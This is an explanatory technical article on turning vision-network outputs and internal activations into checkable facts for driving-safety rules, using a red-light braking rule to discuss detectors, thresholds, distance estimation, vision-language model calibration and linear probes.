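# Extracting checkable facts from neural vision networks and testing whether they survive changed images

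## What it takes to turn an image into a checkable fact

A vision network is a program that takes an image and outputs numbers, which can represent a label for the picture, the position of an object in it, or a steering command. Engineers run the network on many example images and adjust its internal numbers until the outputs match the answers they want, rather than writing its rules by hand. Even when an output is accurate, an inspector may not be able to tell what caused it. A brake command of 0.7 could be a response to a red light or to a shadow on the road. Extracting checkable facts means converting such numbers into statements that are true or false of the scene, such as "the light is red", so that a person or another program can compare them with the scene and with the traffic rules. Robustness tests then alter the image, for example by adding fog or repainting a lamp, and record which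 statements change.

Demand for checkable facts comes largely from safety engineering. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that requirements such as avoiding collisions and obeying rules refer to objects, their positions and how they change over time, not to pixels or a network's internal features.

One example runs through everything that follows. A car with a forward camera approaches a junction. A network takes each camera image and either drives the car, by putting out a planned path, or advises the driver or some other software. The car must obey one rule: if the light is red and less than 40 m away, brake. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if, then":

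red(light) ∧ distance(light) < 40 m → brake

"The light" here means the light that governs the car's own lane, a qualification that causes more trouble than the colour does.

### Why nobody can write the rule over pixels

The right-hand side of the rule is easy to make precise, because "brake" is a condition on a few output numbers. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a driving model that states a decision in words and also plans a path. The paper classifies a planned path as stopping if the planned speed after three seconds is below 0.5 m/s, and as slowing if that speed is more than 1 m/s below the current one.

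The left-hand side is harder to write. A two-megapixel colour image holds about six million numbers, and "red light" would have to become a formula over them. A first attempt might require a patch of pixels with high red values and low green and blue ones. Tail lamps and shop awnings would also satisfy this formula, and it would miss a lit lamp that glare has bleached nearly white. Fixing it means adding clauses about the housing, the viewing angle, the weather and the other lamps, and the list is never complete.

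Cheng and colleagues (2019) gave the standard statement of this difficulty for driving in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. A direct perception network estimates driving quantities, such as the next point to steer towards, straight from the image, without first listing the objects in view. Safety verification of such a network asks whether any image that meets an input condition can produce a forbidden output. In their example, the input condition is that the road bends strongly to the right, and the forbidden output is steering strongly to the left. The forbidden output can be written as a few linear inequalities, but they say it is "practically impossible to characterize input specifications from images" as constraints on the input variables. A person can tell whether a given image shows a road bending strongly to the right, but nobody has a formula for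 the set of all such images.

There is reason to think that better engineering will not remove the obstacle. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider a car that must slow down for a stop sign. They observe that anyone who could define stop signs in terms of pixels could program the detector directly, without machine learning. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes including the image-generating simulator in the verification, makes the same point about pedestrians. It adds that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and one cannot describe which ones do.

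Some properties can be stated in terms of pixels. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input region and one on the output. It gives local robustness as the standard case, in which a classifier must assign the same label to a given image and to every slightly perturbed copy of it. Local robustness can be stated without defining a red light because it refers to a particular photograph instead. Cheng and colleagues say that verification research had largely kept to such properties for this reason.

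Writing the formula over the numbers inside the network instead of the pixels does not help either. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that the internal variables of a learned model of the environment typically have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a guarantee over a set of them covers. For example, a guarantee that applies when activation 412 is between 0.2 and 0.9 is of little use to someone who wants to know about red lights.

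Researchers instead learn the missing condition from examples. Cheng and colleagues have people label images as showing the property or not, then train a small classifier to reproduce the labels from the network's late-layer values. The classifier's "yes" replaces the formula. They explicitly assume that the classifier is right on every possible image, including those it wasn't trained on. If it wrongly answers "no", the proof skips an image it should have covered, without warning, and the guarantee becomes statistical.

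### The chain from image to rule

A network *f* has an encoder *E*, which turns the image *x* into a vector, and a head *H*, which turns that vector into an output, so that *f*(*x*) = *H*(*E*(*x*)). A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for an image, and the embedding is the activation vector at the end of the encoder. A perceptual predicate is a statement about a scene that is true or false of an image, such as red(light). A grounding function takes the image, or the network's response to it, and returns the predicate's truth value or its probability. The term "grounding" comes from an older question about how symbols get their meaning. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of the car industry's software safety standard ISO 26262, raises this question for specifications, since logic needs constants and predicates that a pixel array does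 not supply.

Put together, the steps are:

image *x* → activation *z* → score *s* = *q*(*z*) → threshold *s* ≥ *τ* → truth value → rule

Suppose the scoring function *q* gives 0.83 for red(light) and the threshold *τ* is 0.5, so the predicate is true. A second scoring function estimates the distance at 34 m, which is below 40 m, so the other predicate is also true. The rule now requires braking, and a program can check whether the planned path slows down. The score may come from one of the network's ordinary output heads, from a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the activations), or from a concept bottleneck (a layer of named facts that the decision has to pass through).

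Commit2Drive contains a working example of this chain. Its perception heads output scored boxes around objects, and the program keeps those that score above 0.3. It writes these boxes and the detected light for the car's lane as fixed sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego" ("ego" is the field's word for the car itself). A rule then removes KEEP and ACCEL from a list of four speed decisions, and the model chooses between STOP and SLOW.

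Here, a fact is a predicate and the truth value that the extraction assigns it for one image, which may be wrong. Zheng and colleagues warn against letting later software treat uncertain predictions as "unquestionable symbolic facts". They want the interface to include units, an uncertainty estimate and a way to report "unknown" with each value.

### Correct, faithful, stable

People discussing whether a network "really sees" the red light tend to conflate three questions. Each needs different evidence, and a fact can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

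A fact is correct if it agrees with the scene, and measuring this takes an independent record of the truth, from human labels or a simulator. Zhang and colleagues used a simulator to examine ORION, an earlier driving model with two routes to the same fact. Its perception heads detect the light, and its language head answers a question about it. Over 26,638 frames, the perception heads were right about whether there was a red light for the car's lane 95.7% of the time, and the language head 95.5%. The two still contradicted each other on 7.1% of frames, which implies that both were wrong on fewer than 1% of frames. Two almost equally accurate grounding functions on one network can therefore return different facts for the same image. The perception heads were right about whether any light governed the lane on 94.4% of frames. When they reported one, they were right about whether it was red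 on 99.1% of frames, so colour was the smaller problem. These accuracies somewhat overstate the model's ability, because it reported a governing light on only 2,138 frames, about 8%, and a program that always answered "no red light" would also score high.

A fact is faithful if it agrees with the information that the network uses for its decision. A fact obtained with a separate detector can be correct without being faithful. Xie and colleagues propose training a second network *g* to recognise stop signs and checking the rule "if *g*(*x*) = yes, then *f*(*x*) = decelerate" on the driving network *f*. Suppose that, at the junction, *g* recognises red lights without error, but *f* has learned to brake when the tail lamps of the car in front light up, as they usually do at a red light. On every image of cars queuing at a red light, *g* returns "red", *f* brakes, and the rule holds. The fact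 is correct but unfaithful as an account of *f*, because *f* does not use the traffic light in its decision and would drive through a red light on an empty road.

Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train *g* on different data from *f*, and they also prefer a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This independence makes *g* well suited to judging what *f* does, and a check that includes the empty road would return it as a counterexample. But it also means that *g* offers no evidence about why *f* behaves as it does. The reverse case is just as easy to construct. If a network mistakes a red billboard for a traffic light and brakes, the fact extracted from it, "the light is red", is false of the scene but correctly reflects why the network braked.

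Taking the score from *f*'s own activations only narrows the gap, because a network can hold information that it does not use. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, a linear classifier cannot recover the visual information from the last layer. In a cognitive failure, the classifier can recover it, but the model still answers wrongly.

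Evidence from current driving models suggests that this worry is practical. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out a reason before they plan a path. They erased the object named in the reason from the camera frames and ran the models again. The new text no longer cited the erased object, so the stated facts did track the scene, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre stated in the new text. On unedited scenes, one of the models, Alpamayo-1.5, ended up on the side stated in its text in 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues report a similar mismatch in MindDrive, whose stated speed decision differed from its planned path on 83.5% of frames. Both results concern stated manoeuvres more than bare predicates like red(light),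 so they count against a model's verbal account of itself but are weaker evidence about facts taken from its perception heads.

Whether a fact should keep its truth value when the image changes depends on the kind of change. Light fog is a fact-preserving change because the lamp is still red, so red(light) should stay true. Recolouring the lit lamp from red to green is a fact-changing edit, so red(light) should become false. The usual measure of stability under fact-preserving changes is the flip rate, the share of facts whose truth value differs between an image and its altered copy.

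A grounding function can have a low flip rate and still be wrong. One that returns "not red" for every image has a flip rate of zero in any fog, but it is wrong at every red light. Real systems can come close to this. TransFuser++, a driving model included in *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator, often predicts the simulator's default orientation for parked cars, whichever way they actually face. A fact based on that prediction would do very well in a fog test. The error can be found only by comparing the fact with the scene or by making an edit that should change the answer. Certified robustness has the same limit. It is a proof that an output keeps its value for every image in a stated set around a given one, but that value may be wrong.

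### Where the chain can break

The first step is to choose a vocabulary of predicates, because a fact cannot be extracted without a predicate to express it. Commit2Drive's facts include the colour of the light but not the distance to the stop line. While driving, the model therefore excludes KEEP and ACCEL at any red light for its lane, whatever the distance, and it cannot express the running example's "less than 40 m". *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) measured what a vocabulary contributes by giving a fixed vision-language model predicates computed from recorded geometry, maps and traffic-control data. The model's accuracy on traffic-light questions rose from 53.2% to 71.5%. Its accuracy stayed near 89% on questions about weather and lighting, for which no predicates were defined. Because the predicates came from recorded data rather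 than the network's perception, the gain is an upper estimate of what extracted facts would bring.

Extraction fails when the activations do not contain the fact, or when the grounding function cannot recover it. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with a network developed by Audi that computes the next waypoint on a motorway. They tried to train a classifier on its late layers to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes, but the result "almost acts like fair coin flipping". They attribute this to the network compressing an image into a few steering numbers and discarding information it does not need to compute them. If they are right, the failure shows that little information about the neighbouring cars remained in the late layers to influence the waypoint.

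Even a good score becomes a fact only when someone chooses a threshold. A distant red lamp that scores 0.35 counts as present if the threshold is 0.3 but absent if it is 0.5. Lowering the threshold detects more faint lamps but also mistakes more reflections for lamps. Zheng and colleagues argue that a formal specification alone cannot supply such values, and that engineers have to calibrate them by testing around known failures, which provides empirical evidence but no guarantee. The 40 m limit is also a threshold, and a distance estimate that is 3 m too high wrongly places a light at 38 m beyond it.

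Finally, a rule can be wrong even when every fact is right. Zhang and colleagues' first set of traffic rules forbade only acceleration at a red light, so a car holding a steady speed towards the stop line broke no rule. A vision-language model used as a reviewer flagged such cases, and they added a rule that also forbids keeping speed when the stop line lies within the distance the car covers in three seconds plus 5 m. The rule in the running example has a similar gap because its limit is fixed at 40 m, which matches that formula only at 42 km/h. At 60 km/h the formula gives 55 m, so if a red light is 50 m ahead, their rule forbids keeping speed while the example's rule requires nothing.

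## Facts read from what a network outputs

Facts are easiest to read from a network's output, because its designers have already given that output a meaning. A detector outputs labelled boxes around objects. A direct perception network outputs a quantity, such as the distance to the light. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and outputs words. A grounding function turns any of these outputs into facts such as red(light) or distance(light) < 40 m, and most of the errors come from details of that function that seem trivial.

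### From a box to red(light)

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a width and height in pixels, a class such as "red", and a score between 0 and 1. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) trained several standard detectors to find traffic lights. For the German DriveU dataset, they used 20 classes. One is "off", and the rest combine a state (red, yellow, red-yellow or green) with a pictogram (a full disc or one of four arrow patterns).

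The predicate then follows from a definition: red(light) is true if some box governs the car's lane, has a red class, and scores at least *τ*. Someone must still decide how to handle unclear cases. German lights show red and yellow together just before green, and the program should count that state as red because the car must still wait. If two lights govern the lane and the detector labels one red and the other green, the definition returns "red", which is the safer reading for a braking rule. If the detector returns no box, the definition returns "false", even though the detector may have missed a light. Logicians call this the closed world assumption, under which anything not known to be true counts as false.

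Detectors miss lights often enough for this to matter. On the DriveU test images, the largest version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector, reached a precision of 0.75 (the share of reported boxes that are right) and a recall of 0.54 (the share of real lights that the detector reports). The test was strict because it included small, distant lights and required each box to match in both colour and pictogram. When Polley and colleagues ignored the pictograms, mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds, rose from 0.61 to 0.72.

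They then put the detector in a test car and drove it around Karlsruhe. It almost always got the colours right, but it often reported lights in scenes that had none. Its mean average precision on newly labelled images from these drives was only 0.28. Further training with 9,000 images from the same car, some held back for validation, raised it to 0.959. Part of the initial drop came from pictograms that had no class in the original training data.

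### Choosing the light that governs the lane

At a large junction, several traffic lights are in view, and most of them are for lanes other than the car's. To find the right one, Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, stores the position of every light in a detailed map and projects it into the camera image. Polley and colleagues argue that small errors in the map, the camera calibration and the car's estimated position make the projection unreliable, so the software has to search a large region of the image. The method also works only on streets that have been mapped, including the height of each light.

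Their alternative uses the arrows painted on the road. A detector finds the arrows with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.90. A small classifier then predicts whether each arrow belongs to the car's lane from its type, size and position in the image. A program matches the arrow to a light. For example, it matches a right-turn arrow to a right-arrow light, or to a full disc if there is no such light. Near the stop line, where the arrows are no longer in view, the program uses those detected in earlier frames.

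The classifier was right for 96% of arrows on held-out DriveU images, not counting errors in detecting the lights and matching them. In the test car, the arrow detector still worked but the classifier did not, and Polley and colleagues conclude that it needs retraining on data from that car. The classifier's inputs are image coordinates, which depend on the camera and its position.

The movement of other traffic can also indicate which light controls which lane. *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) compares each light's state over time with how vehicles move in each lane, and adds up the evidence for every light-lane pair. Its conservative baseline assigns every light to every lane, so a car using it would stop for any red light in view, even one for another lane, but would never ignore a red light because of a wrong assignment.

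*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the nuPlan driving dataset, infers a traffic light's colour from the movement of vehicles. The method labels a light green if vehicles are moving along the path it controls, and "unknown" if there are no vehicles to observe. It recovered 5.2 times as many statuses as YOLOv3, an older detector that classified only 66.4% of the visible lights correctly. The method suits labelling recorded drives, but it assumes that drivers obey the lights, so nobody could use its facts to check whether they do.

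### What the score threshold does

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 frames, 100 of which show a red light for the car's lane. With *τ* = 0.5 it finds 80 of them and raises 9 false alarms. With *τ* = 0.2 it finds 95 and raises 90 false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises recall from 80% to 95% but reduces precision from 90% to 51%. A threshold can remove both kinds of error only if the detector gives every real red light a higher score than every reflection and tail lamp.

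Published scores help little with this choice. Polley and colleagues follow the usual convention of keeping every box that scores above 0.001, up to 300 per image, and compute their measures from those boxes. These measures are useful for comparing detectors across all thresholds, but an engineer cannot learn from them how many red lights a car will miss at a threshold of 0.3.

If the score were a true probability *p* that the light is red, the threshold would depend only on how harmful each error is. Let *M* be the harm of missing a red light and *F* the harm of braking when the light isn't red. Braking is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake at any probability above 0.05. That threshold is right only if one in twenty boxes scoring 0.05 is a red light.

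A program can also use two thresholds, returning "true" above 0.6, "false" below 0.1 and "unknown" in between. This separates weak evidence from no evidence, but it doesn't help when the detector returns no box for a light.

### Reading a distance

A direct perception network can output the distance to the governing light without drawing boxes, and the grounding function is then a single comparison with the 40 m limit. The output has units, so an engineer can check it against a laser measurement, and it is well suited to proofs. However, an inspector cannot tell which light the number refers to. A network trained only to output a distance will also output one when no light is in view, unless its designers add a separate output for whether a light is present.

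A related kind of network estimates the depth of every pixel. Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Plants Don't Walk on the Street*, used one to compute predicates for the distance between two objects, alongside predicates for their colours. They gave each predicate a truth value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, which avoids a sudden jump at a threshold. They took the object outlines from human labels, so their study illustrates such predicates but doesn't show how reliably they can be computed from camera images alone.

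Simple geometry shows how precise a distance from one camera can be. If a light has real height *H* and is *h* pixels tall in the image, and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, its distance is

*d* = *fH*/*h*

Take *f* = 2000 and *H* = 1 m. A light that is 40 pixels tall is 50 m away, and one that is 50 pixels tall is 40 m away. An error of Δ*h* pixels changes the estimate by about

Δ*d* ≈ (*d*²/*fH*) Δ*h*

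At 50 m, a 2-pixel error therefore moves the estimate by about 2.5 m. At 100 m, where the light is only 20 pixels tall, the same error moves it by about 10 m, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. A trained network does not have to use this formula, but it has the same weakness to the extent that it relies on apparent size.

The predicate distance(light) < 50 m is true exactly when the light is more than 40 pixels tall. A light at 49 m is 40.8 pixels tall. If the detector draws the box one pixel too short, the estimate becomes 50.3 m and the predicate becomes false, although an error of 1.3 m is harmless in the distance itself. With errors of up to 2 pixels, any light between 47.6 m and 52.6 m away can be placed on either side of the 50 m limit. A car at 50 km/h covers that stretch in 0.36 seconds. In that time a camera running at 40 frames per second, like the one in Polley and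 colleagues' car, takes about 14 images, and the predicate may switch repeatedly between true and false from one image to the next. At 30 m, a 2-pixel error shifts the estimate by only 0.9 m, so the predicate stays true.

A margin protects against the worse of the two errors. If the program returns "true" whenever the box is more than 38 pixels tall, it never misses a light closer than 50 m, as long as the error stays within 2 pixels. But it sometimes reports lights up to 55.6 m away as near. A margin set in pixels is better than one set in metres, because two pixels correspond to 2.6 m at this threshold but to 11 m at a threshold of 100 m.

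The program can return "unknown" when a measurement is too close to the limit to give a definite answer. For the 40 m limit in the running example, it can return "true" above 52 pixels, "false" below 48 and "unknown" in between, which covers estimates from 38.5 m to 41.7 m. The "true" and "false" answers are then correct as long as the error bound holds. The braking rule can treat "unknown" as "true", while the record still shows that the measurement was inconclusive.

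The error bound covers only errors in *h*. If this housing is 0.9 m tall instead of 1 m, a light 38 m away is 47.4 pixels tall and the formula gives 42.2 m, so the program wrongly returns a definite "false". An error in *H* shifts the estimate by the same percentage at every distance, so it needs its own margin. The car also moves during processing, which took 52 milliseconds on average from camera to display in Polley and colleagues' car. In that time, a car at 50 km/h comes 0.7 m closer to the light.

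### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, so an engineer can ask it about any predicate that can be phrased as a question, such as "Is the light for the car's lane red?" The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in its answer. A grounding function can take the most likely word as the fact or use the probabilities themselves.

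Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, give a rule for reading them. Their prompt allows the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that there is not enough evidence. The rule has three steps:

1. Read the model's probabilities for the tokens "true", "false" and "null".
2. If "null" has the largest of the three, return 0.5.
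3. Otherwise, return P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)).

Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "true", 0.15 to "false" and 0.20 to "null" for red(light). The rule returns 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. If a lorry hides the light and the probabilities become 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40, it returns 0.5.

Azran and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to split its probability evenly between "true" and "false" when it cannot see the object, because models usually train on questions that the image can answer. A question about a hidden object is unlike that training data, and there is no reason to trust the resulting probabilities. If models did split their probability evenly in these cases, "null" would be unnecessary.

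However, a small change in the probabilities can greatly change the rule's result. With 0.45 for "true", 0.05 for "false" and 0.44 for "null", it returns 0.9, which is near certainty. If "true" and "null" swap values, each changes by only 0.01, but the rule returns 0.5, which means ignorance. Similarly, a single pixel can reverse a distance predicate near its threshold.

To combine several images, Azran and colleagues convert each probability into odds and multiply the odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so starting from even odds, two such images give 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. An answer of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and changes nothing, as it should when an image does not show the light. This method works only if the images are independent evidence. Ten consecutive frames with the same glare on the lamp may all contain the same mistake, and multiplying their odds would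 then give a false fact a probability close to 1. A planner can also use the combined probabilities to work with a set of possible facts instead of a single guess.

### How often the answers are right

The most direct evidence for driving comes from small models. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) asked nine models with fewer than 4 billion parameters simple questions about objects 5 to 50 m away in traffic scenes. They chose small models because a car's computer has limited memory. A 78-billion-parameter model needs about 156 GB, and a common in-car computer has at most 64 GB. The best small model averaged about 60%, compared with about 85% for people, although only 23 people took part.

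One set of questions asked for the colour of a traffic light in simulated images, with red, yellow and green almost equally common. Every model scored significantly below the human participants, including a 78-billion-parameter model added for comparison. The models had the most trouble with left and right. When asked which way a person in a real street scene was walking, they all scored close to chance, while people were right 92% of the time. They may therefore also be unreliable for any predicate about which lane a light or a car belongs to. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

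Larger and more recent models do well on tidier scenes. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) tests three models that turn images of robot tasks into lists of facts. Each model first lists the objects, then fills in predicates from a template that accepts only listed objects, so it cannot produce a badly formed fact. The prompt contains three worked examples. The table gives the models' F1 scores for predicates. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 1 means that the list contains every true fact and no false ones.

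| Scenes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured blocks, real photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 2D drawings | 0.986 | 0.898 | 0.846 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 2D drawings, disks identified by colour | 0.868 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 3D renderings | 0.950 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| Kitchen | 0.851 | 0.695 | 0.754 |

Kitchen scenes were the hardest, and Azirar and colleagues blame small objects that look alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro named every kitchen object correctly but scored only 0.851 on predicates, so its errors were in the properties and relations. The models also had trouble learning predicates that never change during a task from a few examples. Azirar and colleagues suggest that objects are easier to identify by colour than by size. That may be true of naming them, but in the 2D Hanoi drawings two of the three models got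 lower predicate scores when the disks differed by colour.

Many scenes can also contain errors even when the F1 score is high. If a scene has 20 facts and each is independently right 97% of the time, all 20 are right in only 54% of scenes. Mistral Small had an F1 score of 0.969 on drawings of blocks, but only 32% of the planning problems built from its output led to a valid plan. Some of these failures came from mistakes it made in reading the written goals.

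In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B left out true facts more often than they added false ones. The tasks included blurred and partly obscured photographs of real blocks. With one prompting method, GPT-5.2's facts about the scene had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.80. A typical error was to report that a block is on the table but omit that nothing is on top of it. Under the closed world assumption, each omission becomes a false statement, so the dangerous error for the car is to omit red(light), because the light is then taken not to be red.

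Recall depended heavily on the prompt. On the same images, Qwen3-VL-235B's recall was 0.75 with one prompting scheme and below 0.06 with another. One of the schemes asked the model about each possible fact separately, much as Azran and colleagues do, but this gave no advantage. The prompt is therefore part of the grounding function, and accuracy measured with one prompt does not carry over to another.

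Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, argue that classifiers built only from prompts are brittle in cluttered or unfamiliar scenes. They instead train a small classifier for each predicate on features from a large vision network. Across seven robot domains, their full system succeeded two to four times as often as methods that rely on prompts, though this compares whole planning systems, not just their predicates.

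### When 0.9 does not mean nine times in ten

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the facts are true, so that 80% of the facts with a probability of 0.8 are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect score. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

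*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. On 2,000 general questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 0.999 but an accuracy of 55.6%, for a calibration error of 0.443. Every answer fell into the top confidence bin, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper notes that its method of combining token probabilities over short answers may explain part of this. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M had a calibration error of 0.228, and its answers fell into several bins, so its confidence was at least somewhat informative.

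A token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, given the prompt and the image. It can differ from how often the model is right for several reasons, one of which is that the prompt alone can make a word likely. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes-or-no questions about dialogues in which two people work from maps. Its average confidence was 0.912 when it received both maps and 0.863 when it received only the text, so most of its confidence did not depend on the maps.

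The same experiment shows a lean towards "yes". With both maps, the calibration error was 0.094 on questions whose right answer was "yes" and 0.403 on those whose right answer was "no". The overall error of 0.174 is a fairer measure of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident when tested only on cases where its usual answer is wrong. The lean still matters when writing prompts, because a model with it would raise false alarms when asked "Is the light red?" and miss red lights when asked "Is the light green?"

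Spelling variants can also change the extracted fact. A model may divide its probability among "Yes", "yes" and "YES", which are different tokens. Suppose it gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.25 to "yes" and 0.35 to "No". Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives yes a normalised probability of 0.46, so the answer is recorded as no. Including "yes" raises that probability to 0.61, and the recorded answer becomes yes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) therefore adds up all the variants of each answer before normalising. Azran and colleagues' rule, as they state it, reads a single token for each answer and would benefit from the same step. Free text is harder to handle, because a correct answer can take many forms and, as *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) notes, their token probabilities do not add up cleanly to a confidence in the answer.

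The standard repair is temperature scaling. Before the model's raw scores become probabilities, the program divides them by a number *T*, which an engineer fits on labelled examples. In a true-or-false question with *T* = 3, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.79. The order of the answers stays the same and no probability crosses 0.5, so temperature scaling corrects no facts if the threshold is 0.5. It helps when the threshold lies elsewhere, as with the braking threshold of 0.05, or when later software uses the probability itself. If a model's confidence is always the same, temperature scaling can't make it show which answers are wrong. Scaling Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 0.999 down to 0.556 would make the model calibrated on average, but its right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence.

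Azran and colleagues use "weakly calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that for every image and every predicate, the probability of the correct value exceeds that of the incorrect one by some fixed amount. Their guarantee that repeated observation eventually leads to a workable plan depends on this condition. Even one confident mistake about a visible object violates it, though they present it as a modest demand that the model be persistently better than guessing on what it can see. Such mistakes occur. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 answers in which the main cause of confident errors was that the model had misperceived a visual attribute or made one up.

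Each use also needs its own calibration. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* found no single confidence threshold that worked across its tasks for either model it tested. For the car, this means fitting *T* and the threshold separately for red(light) and for the distance predicate, using images from the car's own camera on the streets where it will drive.

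## Facts read from a network's internal activations

A driving network that outputs only a planned path may still compute the colour of a traffic light internally. To read such a fact, engineers train a small classifier on the network's activations and leave the network unchanged.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose engineers want to read red(light) from one layer. They collect 1,000 camera images, half with a red light for the car's lane and half without, run each one through the network, and record the activation vector *z* at that layer. They then fit a weight for every activation, which together form a vector *w*, and a single number *b*, the bias, so that the score

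*s* = *w*·*z* + *b*

is above zero for the images with a red light and below zero for the others. The product *w*·*z* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. On a new image, the predicate is true if *s* > 0. This classifier is a linear probe.

Suppose there are only two activations, with *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5. An image with *z* = (2, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe classifies the light as red. An image with *z* = (1, 2) scores −1, so the probe classifies the light as not red. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, also converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). This probability, 0.82 for the first image, needs calibration like any other.

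The probe is deliberately simple because a large classifier could compute the colour from edges and brightness values, and its success would then be weak evidence about what the network computes. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of values the network has already computed.

A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models on greyscale images of objects. At the end of the vision encoder, a linear probe could barely read certain information about the object, but that information became readable again in later layers. Those layers receive the image only through the encoder, so the information must have passed through it in a form that the earlier probe missed.

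Probes normally need labelled images. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes how to build probes for vision-language models without labels. The method approximates the language part of the model with a linear function, so that a written prompt sets the probe's weights.

### From a probe to a concept direction

The weight vector *w* is also the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. Researchers call it a concept direction or, after a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a concept activation vector. The same fit produces both the probe, which reads a fact from one image, and the vector, which describes how a network responds to a concept in general.

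Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, set out the standard procedure. A linear classifier learns to separate images of the concept from randomly chosen images, and its weights give the vector *v*. For each image of a class, the method then computes how the class score would change if the activation moved slightly along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*z*)·*v*

Here *g* is the part of the network from that layer to the class score, and its gradient ∇*g* lists how much the score changes per unit of each activation. The result is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. If a small step towards "red light" raises the brake output on 170 of 200 braking images, the result is 0.85. A random direction would give about 0.5. Because only the sign of *S* counts, a tiny effect on every image gives the same result as a large one.

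The vector also depends on more than the concept it is named for. Suppose one activation measures redness plus glare and another measures glare alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so *w* = (1, −1). But when a light turns red, only the first activation rises, so the activations move along (1, 0). Wenkmann and Garreau point to a variant by Pahde and colleagues (2025) that uses the direction that best tracks the strength of the concept, which makes it more robust to noise. The classifier's weights are suitable for reading the fact, but the variant is better for altering the activation to see what the network does.

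### How repeatable a concept direction is

Early work on these vectors left open whether training one twice would give the same result. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, tested this on three object detectors and three image classifiers, all convolutional networks. For the detectors, the concepts were heads, torsos and legs, and for the classifiers, stripes, zigzags and dots. They trained each vector 15 times from different starting conditions, with 80 images per concept for training and 20 for testing. Their measure is a product:

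stability = separation × consistency

Separation is the vectors' average F1 score in distinguishing one concept from the others. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between vectors from different runs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Probes can classify images well and still point in clearly different directions. In the seventh of ten layers tested in YOLOv5, vectors fitted to the full activation map had an F1 score of 0.941 but a cosine similarity of only 0.664, an angle of about 48 degrees. This disagreement hardly affects reading a fact, but it matters for any claim about the direction itself.

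Averaging the activations over all image positions before training made the vectors much shorter and more repeatable. In YOLOv5, it raised stability from 0.199 to 0.732 in the shallowest tested layer, and stability reached 0.915 in the sixth. However, averaging discards the concept's position, which a program needs to pick out the traffic light for the car's lane. The best layer was the sixth of ten in two detectors and the ninth in the other. More training images helped, with little gain beyond 40 to 60, and Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that at least 60 per concept are necessary in most cases.

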